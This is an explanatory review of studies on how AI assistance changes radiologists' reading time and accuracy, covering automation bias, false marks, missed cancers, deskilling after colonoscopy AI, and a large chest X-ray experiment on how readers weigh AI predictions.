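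The software outlines each lesion and gives its size and position. This is more useful to a radiologist who has to record those details for every lesion than to one looking only for metastases. Only about 230 of the software's 626 marks were on metastases. Most of the others were on lesions that the radiologist did not need to report in the second task but still had to look at and dismiss.

The small overall saving on the second task also came entirely from the three junior radiologists, who went from 38 seconds to 29. The three seniors slowed from 10 seconds to 12. Yoon and colleagues think that experts who already read very quickly may lose time by looking at both the original and the marked images. The seniors may have gained some sensitivity from the extra two seconds, though. The published figures imply that it rose from 60% to about 64%, while their specificity fell from 95.8% to 94.7%.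 The company that makes the software funded the study.

### Junior and senior readers

Junior readers also saved the most time in a study of mammograms in Singapore. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) had 17 radiologists read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. Thirteen of the readers were residents, who were still training in radiology, and four were fully trained consultants. The AI software showed them a risk score and a heat map.

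| Readers | Time unaided | Time with AI | Average saving | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 junior residents | 70.0 s | 50.1 s | 19.7 s | 56.9% → 61.6% | 94.6% → 96.3% |
| 4 senior residents | 58.2 s | 50.1 s | 8.1 s | 55.4% → 64.1% | 96.7% → 96.7% |
| 4 consultants | 81.0 s | 70.2 s | 10.4 s | 68.5% → 70.5% | 96.0% → 97.0% |

The time savings are the published figures, which differ slightly from the gaps between the average times. No group became less accurate as it got faster, although the consultants' small gains in accuracy could be due to chance. The group that saved the most time did not improve most in accuracy. Senior residents saved the least time, but their sensitivity rose by nearly nine percentage points.

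The main problem is that every reader did the round with AI second. Goh and colleagues left a month's gap and shuffled the cases, but by the second round each reader had already read 500 mammograms and filled in 500 forms. Junior residents probably had the most to learn from that practice, so they might have sped up more than the others even if the software had no effect.

As at Yongin, the readers saved more time when there was less to find, averaging 18.0 seconds on mammograms without cancer and 11.1 seconds on those with it. Fewer than one woman in a hundred in a screening programme has cancer, so the average saving there would be close to 18 seconds if radiologists behaved as they did in the study, though they may behave differently.

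In other studies, results vary on who saves the most time. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, where diagnostic accuracy did not change significantly, a reader with 17 years' experience went from a median of 9 seconds to 3, while readers with one year's experience saved well under a second. In *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification*, three surgeons judging skeletal maturity from X-rays each saved about 10 to 12 seconds, but accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points for the senior surgeon and by 10 and 14 for the two juniors. Both the junior and the senior reader in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* became slower with AI. In the Rotterdam comparison of chest CT reporting times, specialist chest radiologists sped up far more than general radiologists. Most of these studies had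 so few readers that one person's habits could determine the result.

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger test of who becomes more accurate. It analysed the performance of 140 radiologists on 324 chest X-ray cases, with and without AI. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, and the researchers measured how far each estimate was from a reference probability on a 100-point scale. Across all findings, AI reduced one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3.

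The researchers then tried to predict who would benefit, using a model that combined years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. Average error fell by 0.07 points among the radiologists the model predicted would gain more and by 0.09 among those it predicted would gain less, so the model did not identify who benefited more. Each estimate is uncertain by about 0.3 points in either direction, so a modest difference between the groups could still exist. Weaker radiologists also did not reliably gain more than stronger ones.

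That last result contradicts the common belief that AI helps weaker readers most, and Yu and colleagues show how a study can support that belief by mistake. Suppose ten equally skilled radiologists each read 50 X-rays and get 40 right on average, but luck gives some of them 36 and others 44. If they read the X-rays again with a useless tool, most of those radiologists will score closer to 40. The tool will appear to have helped the low scorers and harmed the high scorers. Yu and colleagues avoided this error by measuring each radiologist's unaided skill on one set of cases and the effect of AI on another. When they used the same cases for both, they found a strong but false link between low skill and benefit from AI.

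This problem does not explain the Singapore results, because Goh and colleagues grouped readers by their stage of training, not by their scores. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, also found several studies in which less experienced readers gained more accuracy, though many of the groups it compared contained a single reader. Singh and colleagues found that sensitivity for lung nodules rose by 17 percentage points among junior readers and by 11 in the only study of senior readers. They warn against concluding that juniors benefit more, because the definition of "junior" varied between studies.

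The type of AI prediction may also matter. The radiologists in Yu and colleagues' analysis saw only probabilities, whereas the software in Singapore and in the liver study also showed where to look, which could especially help people who are still learning to search an image. Yu and colleagues did not analyse reading times, so their results do not show whether experience predicts who becomes faster.

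The quality of the AI's prediction was a better guide to whether assistance helped than the radiologist's background was. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference, the radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points. In the rare cases where it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 17 points.

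## Does accuracy hold when decisions are quicker?

Papers that report faster work with AI often add that accuracy held up. This can mean that accuracy rose, that any loss was smaller than a limit the researchers set in advance, or only that the study detected no difference. A hospital can rely on a rise in accuracy or on good evidence that any loss is small, but a study that detected no difference may have been too small to find one.

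### Non-inferiority

Suppose a hospital would accept losing up to 3 percentage points of accuracy in return for faster reading. A non-inferiority test would then check whether the whole 95% interval for the change in accuracy lies above −3 points. The studies in this table are invented.

| Change in accuracy | 95% interval | What the study shows |
|---|---|---|
| +4 points | +1 to +7 | Accuracy rose |
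| 0 points | −2 to +2 | Non-inferior: any loss is probably under 3 points |
| −1.5 points | −2.5 to −0.5 | Accuracy fell, but by less than the margin |
| 0 points | −12 to +12 | No difference detected, but a large loss is possible |

Two of these studies found no change in accuracy. Both results could be reported as "no significant difference", although one makes a loss of more than 2 points very unlikely and the other is consistent with a loss of 12 points.

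Researchers need to choose the margin in advance because afterwards they could pick one just wide enough for their result to pass. They must also judge how much accuracy the saved time is worth, which they cannot determine statistically. A margin of 3 points may be reasonable for false alarms but far too wide for missed cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, cites one large trial, the Swedish breast-screening study MASAI, with a non-inferior result for cancers that appear between screening rounds.

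Small studies rarely produce confidence intervals narrow enough to pass. If a radiologist who is right on 80% of cases reads 20 mammograms unaided and a different 20 with AI, the interval for the difference in accuracy will extend about 25 points either side of zero, even if the AI makes no difference. Narrowing it to 5 points either side would take about 490 mammograms under each condition, or fewer if the radiologist reads the same ones with and without AI.

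### Two faster readings with uncertain accuracy

In *Development and evaluation of a deep incremental learning system for mammography*, Ghahroudi, Ahmadinejad and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists in Tehran 40 mammography examinations, half of them with AI predictions. With the predictions, the average time for a set of 20 examinations fell by 19.5%, from 405 seconds to 326, or from about 20 seconds per examination to 16. Average accuracy went from 76.9% to 80.0%, and the researchers concluded that the radiologists maintained their accuracy.

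The individual results give little support for that. One radiologist's accuracy rose from 80% to 100%, another's fell from 75% to 65%, and the other two barely changed. The 95% interval for the average change, calculated from these four changes, runs from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 23. The data are consistent with a tool that removes almost every error or one that adds about 70% more.

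The time saving was statistically significant, but its cause is uncertain. The radiologists read different examinations with and without AI, and within each collection of images they always read the unaided ones first. They had only a five-minute introduction to the software, so practice with the image viewer may explain part of the gain. Ghahroudi and colleagues acknowledge that the reading order could have affected the times.

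The six radiologists in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* judged 258 lesions, half of them cancers, so their results are more precise. With AI assistance, their median time per case fell from 6.0 seconds to 3.0, and their accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.9%. The interval for the change in accuracy is from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 11.9, which would have met a non-inferiority margin of 3 points but not one of 2. However, the researchers designed the study to detect a rise in AUC, so anyone choosing a margin now would already know the result.

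The AUC rose from 0.921 to 0.953 (interval for the gain: 0.013 to 0.050). It is calculated from the suspicion scores that readers gave, from −100 to +100, and not from their separate decisions about whether to recommend further tests. A reader who raises a cancer's score from 20 to 60 may improve the AUC without changing the decision. Only the decision affects what happens to the patient, so the rise in AUC does not show whether patients would be better off.

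The average also combines readers who changed in opposite directions. The specialist with 17 years' experience, who saved the most time, caught 8 more of the 129 cancers with AI but also recommended tests for 15 more of the 129 harmless lesions. This reader's AUC hardly changed, which suggests that the shift came more from a greater willingness to recommend tests than from a better ability to recognize cancer. The four general radiologists, by contrast, cleared 73% of harmless lesions with AI, up from 58%, while their sensitivity stayed at about 95%.

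All six did the unaided session first and the aided session two weeks later, though the FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

### Splitting accuracy by whether the AI was right

The ultrasound software misclassified 33 of the 258 lesions. The paper reports how many readers were right on each of those 33, so the readers' accuracy on the other 225 can be calculated.

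| | Decisions | Right unaided | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (225 lesions) | 1,350 | 84% | 91% |
| AI wrong (33 lesions) | 198 | 45% | 36% |
| All lesions | 1,548 | 79% | 84% |

With AI, the radiologists made 94 more correct decisions on lesions the software got right and 19 fewer on lesions it got wrong. They also struggled with the second group without AI, so those lesions were probably hard for both people and software. But the drop in correct decisions on them is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003).

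With AI, more of the radiologists also made the same errors. At least five of the six were right on nine of the 33 lesions without AI, but on only four with it. A second doctor is less likely to catch the first one's mistake if both have seen the same wrong prediction.

An invented example shows when the gains outweigh the losses. A professional is right on 85% of cases unaided. With AI, the same person is right on 95% of the cases the AI gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. If the AI is right on a share *p* of cases, then

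- Accuracy with AI = 0.95 × *p* + 0.60 × (1 − *p*)

This equals 85%, the professional's accuracy alone, when *p* is 0.25 / 0.35, or about 71%. If the AI is right more often than that, assistance improves accuracy. The professional reaches 91.5% with an AI that is right in 90% of cases, but only 84.5% with one that is right in 70%, which is slightly worse than working alone.

The next table shows the number of errors in 1,000 cases, assuming that the AI is right on 90% of them and that an unaided professional is equally accurate on the cases the AI gets right and those it gets wrong.

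| | Errors unaided | Errors with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 900 cases the AI gets right | 135 | 45 |
| 100 cases the AI gets wrong | 15 | 40 |
| All 1,000 cases | 150 | 85 |

Total errors fall by 65, so average accuracy improves, but errors on the cases the AI gets wrong rise from 15 to 40. If most of the additional errors are missed cancers and most of the avoided errors are false alarms, patients could be worse off.

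The break-even point also depends on how carefully the professional checks the AI. Suppose the professional saves more time by checking less, and is now right on only 30% of the cases the AI gets wrong. The AI would then have to be right on about 85% of cases, up from 71%, before assistance improved accuracy.

### False alarms on brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested how radiologists respond to false alarms from AI software. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst and bleed around the brain. Nine radiologists in Munich looked for aneurysms on 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries. On ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one aneurysm where there was only a normal vessel structure, such as a loop in an artery or the funnel-shaped start of a small branch.

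Each radiologist read every scan with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. In each session they had AI for about half the scans, so practice could not favour one condition as it could in the ultrasound study. The radiologists did not know the experiment's purpose or how many false marks to expect. Beforehand, the researchers showed them five examples in which the software was right, partly to build their trust in it. The researchers also told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

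Average reading time fell 24%, from 179.4 to 136.0 seconds. Sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, and specificity stayed at 79%. These are averages, and the results differed between groups.

| Readers (three in each group) | Time | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 228.2 → 164.1 s | 69% → 100% | 81% → 66% |
| Moderately experienced | 156.5 → 126.2 s | 97% → 97% | 70% → 79% |
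| Very experienced | 153.5 → 117.9 s | 94% → 97% | 88% → 94% |

Specificity was unchanged overall only because it fell 15 points among the inexperienced readers, who had a year or less of training in brain imaging, and rose in the other two groups. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.20), but three readers and 20 scans are too few to rule out a real decline, and these readers' responses to the false marks suggest that there was one.

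Readers rated each stretch of artery on a scale from "certainly not present" to "certainly present". Without AI, the inexperienced readers chose "certainly not present" in 19 of their 30 judgements of places the software had wrongly marked. When they could see the marks, they chose it in only 7. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, a change that could be due to chance, and the very experienced readers stayed at 19.

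The inexperienced readers also recommended more follow-up with AI. They recommended a further MRI scan in 9 of 30 judgements without AI and 21 of 30 with it. In each condition they also recommended one angiogram, a more invasive test in which doctors thread a tube into an artery and inject dye. The other groups' recommendations did not change significantly.

The inexperienced readers' perfect sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because Kim and colleagues did not test aneurysms that the software had missed. A reader could have found every aneurysm in the test by accepting every mark. Many of the readers assumed the makers had tuned the software to catch as much as possible, and worried little about what it might miss.

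False marks would make up a larger share of the software's findings in ordinary practice than in this study. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of people scanned have an aneurysm, and take a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5% from an earlier review of such software. At those rates, the software would flag about 18 of every 1,000 people correctly and 162 wrongly. Among the study's inexperienced readers, follow-up of false marks rose from 10 in 30 to 22 in 30. The same rise in ordinary practice would mean unnecessary tests for about 65 more people in every 1,000. The number could be lower, because radiologists who see false marks every day may learn to distrust them.

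Legal worries could have the opposite effect. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the AI had marked even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. One added that such findings also unsettle referring doctors, so radiologists have to justify disagreeing with the software.

### Wrong scores on mammograms

In an earlier experiment, experience gave less protection. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides what happens to the patient next. Each mammogram appeared beside a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

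| Readers | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch said it was surprising that even highly experienced radiologists were affected. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a test with only correct suggestions would have missed most of the difference between them.

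These gaps probably exaggerate what would happen in a clinic. The researchers compared different mammograms, not the same ones with and without advice, so the 12 with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to rate. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated and wrong far more often than software in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The researchers measured ratings and confidence, not speed, so the experiment cannot show whether the readers who followed wrong suggestions were also the quickest.

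Dratsch suggests showing how confident the AI is, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Sánchez is more doubtful about explanations because they may raise users' trust in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

### Cancers the software misses

AI software can also be wrong by failing to mark a cancer. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten readers from the British breast-screening programme judge the same 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The readers' median sensitivity for those cancers was 71% (about ten of the 14) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it.

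False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The software gave each mark a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and showed those scoring at least 10, so a low score may have reassured readers about something they would otherwise have reported. The readers also had a median of 14 years' experience, which may be why false marks misled them less than they did the junior readers in Munich.

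The readers took longer when there were more marks to examine. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reading time was 25 seconds for a mammogram with no marks and 34 seconds for one with four or more. In the Korean study of daily chest X-ray reading, the time saved came from images on which the software had flagged nothing. A cancer the software missed is likely to go unnoticed on those images, so readers may be saving part of that time by giving less scrutiny to the cases that most need it.

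The eye-tracking results offer modest support for this. On cancers that the software had missed, readers' eyes settled on a point 0.44 times per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. This change is small compared with the 32-point drop in sensitivity, so readers may also have looked at the cancers and dismissed them. The study was small, and cancers missed by the software made up nearly a quarter of the set, far more than in real screening. If these cancers were that rare, readers might become even less watchful, but each one would also affect average accuracy much less.

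### Accuracy after months with AI

All these experiments measure accuracy while people are using the AI, or in a single unaided session. Regular use of AI could also change how well people work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such an effect at four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. From then on, the clinics used the software on some days and not on others.

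The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into bowel cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the result. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

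Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive without it. But they compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months, so anything else that changed over the winter could also have lowered detection.

Workload is one possible explanation. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre Spain that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, so doctors may have been more tired or had less time. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists. The counts leave out screening colonoscopies, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the counts did. But the additional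 patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

The researchers also had no record of how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they inspect most of the bowel. The study therefore cannot show whether doctors found fewer adenomas because they had become quicker or because they had become less attentive at the same speed.

Detection was also lower than expected on days when the software was on. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, though chance could explain that difference. An earlier trial found that this software raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the rate from 28.4% to about 34%. A loss of skill could explain the shortfall, because doctors still have to bring each part of the bowel into view and judge what the software marks. But a change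 in patients or workload would also lower detection whether the software was on or off, so the comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Detection fell at all four clinics, but most at the two that had started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues note that those two may have had unusually good months before the software arrived and then returned to normal. Among the 19 doctors, the five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

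Even a real decline might not be harmful in itself. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when software reliably takes over one part of the job, doctors may shift their attention to other parts. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off or wrong. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate checks of performance with and without it.

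In reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real. There is already some evidence against the effect. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues a "reassuring signal".

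## Why did AI predictions slightly slow radiologists in a large experiment?

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. With predictions, radiologists took about 4% longer per patient and were no more accurate, although the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. The researchers argue that the radiologists misjudged how much a prediction added to what they had already seen in the image. The researchers conclude that most cases should go to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone.

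### How the experiment worked

The X-rays came from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI, a model called CheXpert, gave a probability for each of several findings, such as fluid around the lung, but did not mark where they were. Radiologists read X-rays in four conditions: with the image alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history included the referring doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used.

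Agarwal and colleagues arranged the readings in three ways, each with a different weakness.

| Arrangement | Radiologists | What each radiologist read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repeats | 159 | 60 patients, 15 in each condition | Different patients with and without AI |
| Four sessions | 33 | 60 patients, each in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions | Radiologists might remember a patient |
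| AI second | 35 | 50 patients, first without AI and then with it | Practice could look like an effect of AI |

The software recorded how long each radiologist actively worked on a patient. There was no time limit, and the researchers did not explicitly tell participants they were being timed. Most participants worked for companies that read scans remotely and paid them per case, so they had a reason to be quick. Those in the four-session arrangement were staff at a Vietnamese hospital group and were not paid to take part.

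For each finding, radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present. Unless they had ruled it out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The standard for judging their answers came from five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, who assessed the same patients. A finding counted as present if the panel's average probability was above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity (a hazy or white patch in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

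### The extra seconds

Radiologists averaged 2.8 minutes per patient. The next table shows how much time and error each kind of information added, compared with reading the X-ray alone. Error is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Information added | Change in time | 95% interval | Change in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
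| AI predictions | +5.9 s | +1.3 to +10.5 s | +0.3 points | −0.5 to +1.1 |
| Clinical history | +8.1 s | +3.2 to +13.1 s | −0.9 points | −1.7 to −0.1 |

With the X-ray alone, radiologists took 154 seconds and their average error was 22.6 points. AI predictions and clinical history both slowed them down, but only the clinical history made them more accurate.

The time estimates leave out the AI-second arrangement because radiologists got much faster with practice. In the four-session arrangement, they took about 80 seconds less per patient in the last session than in the first, perhaps partly because they were seeing the same patients again. An imbalance in the order of the readings could therefore hide or create a difference as small as 6 seconds. The researchers also capped the longest and shortest 5% of times to limit the effect of interruptions.

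The evidence that AI slowed radiologists down is fairly weak. When Agarwal and colleagues adjusted for order and session, AI added an estimated 4.5 seconds in the no-repeats arrangement, with an interval from 1.5 seconds saved to 10.5 lost. When they used only each radiologist's first condition, AI appeared to save 6 seconds, but the interval ran from 38 seconds saved to 25 lost. AI added 11 seconds for radiologists who couldn't win a $120 bonus for accuracy and made almost no difference to time for those who could, though chance could explain the gap.

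The evidence against a large time saving is much stronger. A 27% reduction, as in the meta-analysis by Chen and colleagues, would have saved about 42 seconds in this experiment, which is far outside the main interval.

The predictions gave radiologists more to read and removed little of their other work. The AI did not mark the image, so they still had to search all of it. They also still had to fill in the whole form themselves, which took about 39 clicks per patient.

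### Gains and losses that cancel out

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's judgement would have reached 0.88.

The radiologists took the AI's predictions into account. Without them, their probabilities differed from the AI's by an average of 21 points, and seeing the predictions narrowed that gap by 18.3%. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. Average accuracy stayed flat, which is surprising because moving towards a more accurate source should normally reduce errors.

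The average combines improvements in some cases with harm in others. Radiologists made fewer errors when the AI put the probability of a finding below 20%, but more when it put the probability roughly between 20% and 60%. AI also helped radiologists who would have been unsure without it, but harmed those who would have been confident, and usually right, that the finding was absent.

Someone who used the predictions correctly would not do worse on average in any of these groups, because they could ignore an uninformative prediction. The radiologists must therefore have combined the two sources of information incorrectly.

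### Counting the same evidence twice

The researchers describe this with a model of how people update their beliefs. It uses odds instead of probabilities. A probability of 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. New evidence multiplies the odds by its strength, which is how many times likelier that evidence is when the finding is present than when it is absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

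- log(odds with AI) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds without AI)

The weight *b* is how much the radiologist relies on the AI, and *d* is how much they rely on their own judgement. A radiologist who combines the two correctly has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only the evidence the AI adds to what they already know.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. A prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 9 therefore multiplied them by only about 1.8. They call this underweighting automation neglect. On its own, it would waste some of the AI's information but wouldn't make decisions worse. A radiologist who gives their own judgement full weight but moves too little towards the AI's prediction still moves in the right direction, and changes a decision only when a full correction would have changed it too.

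The more damaging error is to treat the AI's evidence as independent of the radiologist's when both judgements come from the same image. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much independence matters. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't. One flag raises a patient's chance of having the disease to 6.5%, and a second flag based on independent evidence raises it to 83.1%.

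If the AI flagged the patient only because of the same shadow that worried the doctor, its flag adds nothing new. The chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who treats the flags as independent will think it is 83.1%.

Double counting can also push a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have airspace opacity, about the average rate for the two findings in the experiment. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and estimates the probability at 60%, then sees that the AI's figure is 30%. If the AI usually gives a higher figure for X-rays that look this suspicious, 30% is a reason to lower the estimate. But 30% is still twice the average rate, so on its own it looks like evidence that the patient has the finding. A radiologist who adds it to their own evidence at full weight will raise their estimate to 78%. With the weights estimated in the experiment, they will raise it to 64%.

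This matches what happened. When the AI gave a middling probability, radiologists tended to raise their own, whereas correct updating would have lowered it.

To test the explanation further, the researchers compared the AI's evidence on its own with what that evidence added to each radiologist's unaided judgement.

| The AI's evidence taken on its own | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
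|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not overstated | 25% | −9.5 points |
| Right direction, but overstated | 52% | +3.2 points |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by their shares of the readings, these changes add up to a rise of about 0.2 points, because a large gain on a quarter of the readings almost exactly offsets smaller losses on the rest.

A model in which radiologists double-counted the information they shared with the AI fitted the data much better than two models in which they allowed for the overlap. The evidence for automation neglect is weaker, because the estimated weights became almost equal (0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own judgement) when the researchers corrected the unaided probabilities for over- and underconfidence. The double-counting model still fitted best after this correction. All these estimates assume that the probabilities radiologists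 entered capture all the information that both they and the AI drew from the image.

AI's effect also varied among radiologists, 48% of whom improved on the two main findings. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data for 15 findings, counting an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the panel's. By that measure, average accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from AI. A match one standard deviation better was associated with an extra gain of 0.5 percentage points (interval 0.1 to 0.9). This fits the idea that people need to know how far to trust their own judgement to use advice well, but the effect is small and was not statistically significant in some of Martin's alternative analyses.

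### Who should read which X-ray?

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI. For each level of the AI's probability, they chose the option with the lowest total:

- Total cost = cost of a missed finding × expected errors + cost of the radiologist's time

The researchers counted a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, based on the radiologists' recommendations about follow-up. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient, with or without AI, and assumed the AI's predictions were free.

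The AI predictions did not save radiologists time, so showing them was worthwhile only if they improved decisions. When the AI's predicted probability was close to zero, radiologists did better with AI than without it, but the AI alone did better still. When the prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without it. Having a radiologist use AI was therefore the best option in few cases.

For airspace opacity, the AI would decide almost every case if a missed finding cost less than $100. As that cost rises, the share of cases that involve a radiologist grows to 51%, and in most of those the radiologist would not see the AI's prediction. Compared with having an unaided radiologist read every case, the policy with the fewest errors would also save $4.90 of the $10 in radiologist time, because radiologists would read fewer cases rather than read faster.

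If radiologists perfectly combined AI predictions with their own information, they would use AI in many more cases. Even then, if a missed finding cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone because a radiologist's input would not change the decision.

This calculation uses the decisions people actually made, so it does not depend on the belief-updating model. The researchers repeated it with the measured reading times instead of the flat $10 and got similar results. But the tool saved no time in this experiment, so we can't tell from this check what would happen with a faster one.

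A rough calculation suggests that speed alone would not change the conclusion much. At the researchers' rate of $3.60 a minute, saving 42 seconds per patient is worth about $2.50. If a missed finding costs $1,000, the saving would offset only one additional missed finding per 400 patients. The saving would matter more if errors cost less, but in that case using the AI alone is already the cheapest option.

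A bigger practical problem is that the calculation covers one finding at a time. If a radiologist still has to open the X-ray to look for a broken rib, letting the AI decide about airspace opacity will save little time. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that radiologists might behave differently if they knew they were receiving only the cases the AI found difficult.

### Would the result hold elsewhere?

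Radiologists in the experiment set sliders instead of writing a report as they normally would. The researchers labelled the sliders with phrases common in reports, such as "unlikely" and "possible". The pattern of gains and losses remained when they reduced each answer to one of six categories, and it was similar for the yes-or-no recommendations about follow-up. Participants also disagreed with the panel about as often as the doctors who had originally reported the X-rays did, on roughly 19% of judgements. These checks support the accuracy results but not the time results, because AI might save time in a hospital by helping to write the report, which it could not do in the experiment.

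Some conclusions depend more than others on the choice of expert panel. Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers tried several alternative standards, including using a lower threshold and counting only the cases on which the panel was clear. Depending on the standard, the average error with AI was between 0.6 points lower and 1.9 points higher, so AI had no large benefit under any of them.

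However, the AI's lead over the radiologists was less stable. When accuracy was measured against the average judgement of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of radiologists, instead of 78%. That standard may favour the participants, who could share mistakes that the Mount Sinai panel did not make. But if it is more accurate than the panel's, the case for letting the AI decide alone is weaker.

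Participants also had little time to learn how the AI behaved. They saw 50 example predictions and had to answer questions about the tool correctly before starting. About 60% had used other AI tools for radiology, but Yu and colleagues found that this experience did not predict who benefited. In the four-session arrangement, AI added about 11 seconds per patient in the first session and 4 or 5 seconds in later ones, though this drop could be due to chance. The AI's effect on accuracy did not clearly improve.

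Each of those radiologists read only 120 X-rays with AI, far fewer than they would in months of daily work, and habits can change over a longer period. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied a hospital rollout of software that flags blood clots in the lung. Radiologists rejected 30% of its positive flags in the first year and 12% by the second, which could reflect either learning or overreliance.

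The AI model dates from 2019. Agarwal and colleagues reply that it resembles later commercial products and outperformed most of their participants, but they did not test a newer one. A better model might make radiologists more accurate and still strengthen the case for using the AI alone. In Amin and colleagues' theory, the outcome depends on how much of the AI's evidence the person already has. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes a person who counts the shared evidence twice less accurate, a stronger one makes them more accurate, and an even stronger one does best without them. With a high overlap, assistance is never the best option. Amin and colleagues assume that people give the AI's prediction full weight, so the points at which one option overtakes another may differ for radiologists who underweight it.

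## Do heatmaps and marked regions add time or save it?

In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists saw probabilities but no marks on the image. A box or heatmap can shorten the search by showing the reader where to look, but the reader also has to inspect it and, if they doubt it, work out why it is there.

In the chest X-ray experiment *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, the three radiologists reached a nodule 1.3 seconds sooner when a box correctly marked it, but took 4.9 seconds longer per X-ray. They spent part of that extra time looking over more of the lungs. Each of them also found more of these nodules, by 13 to 22 percentage points. All three did the session with boxes first, so practice or memory may have made the session without boxes quicker.

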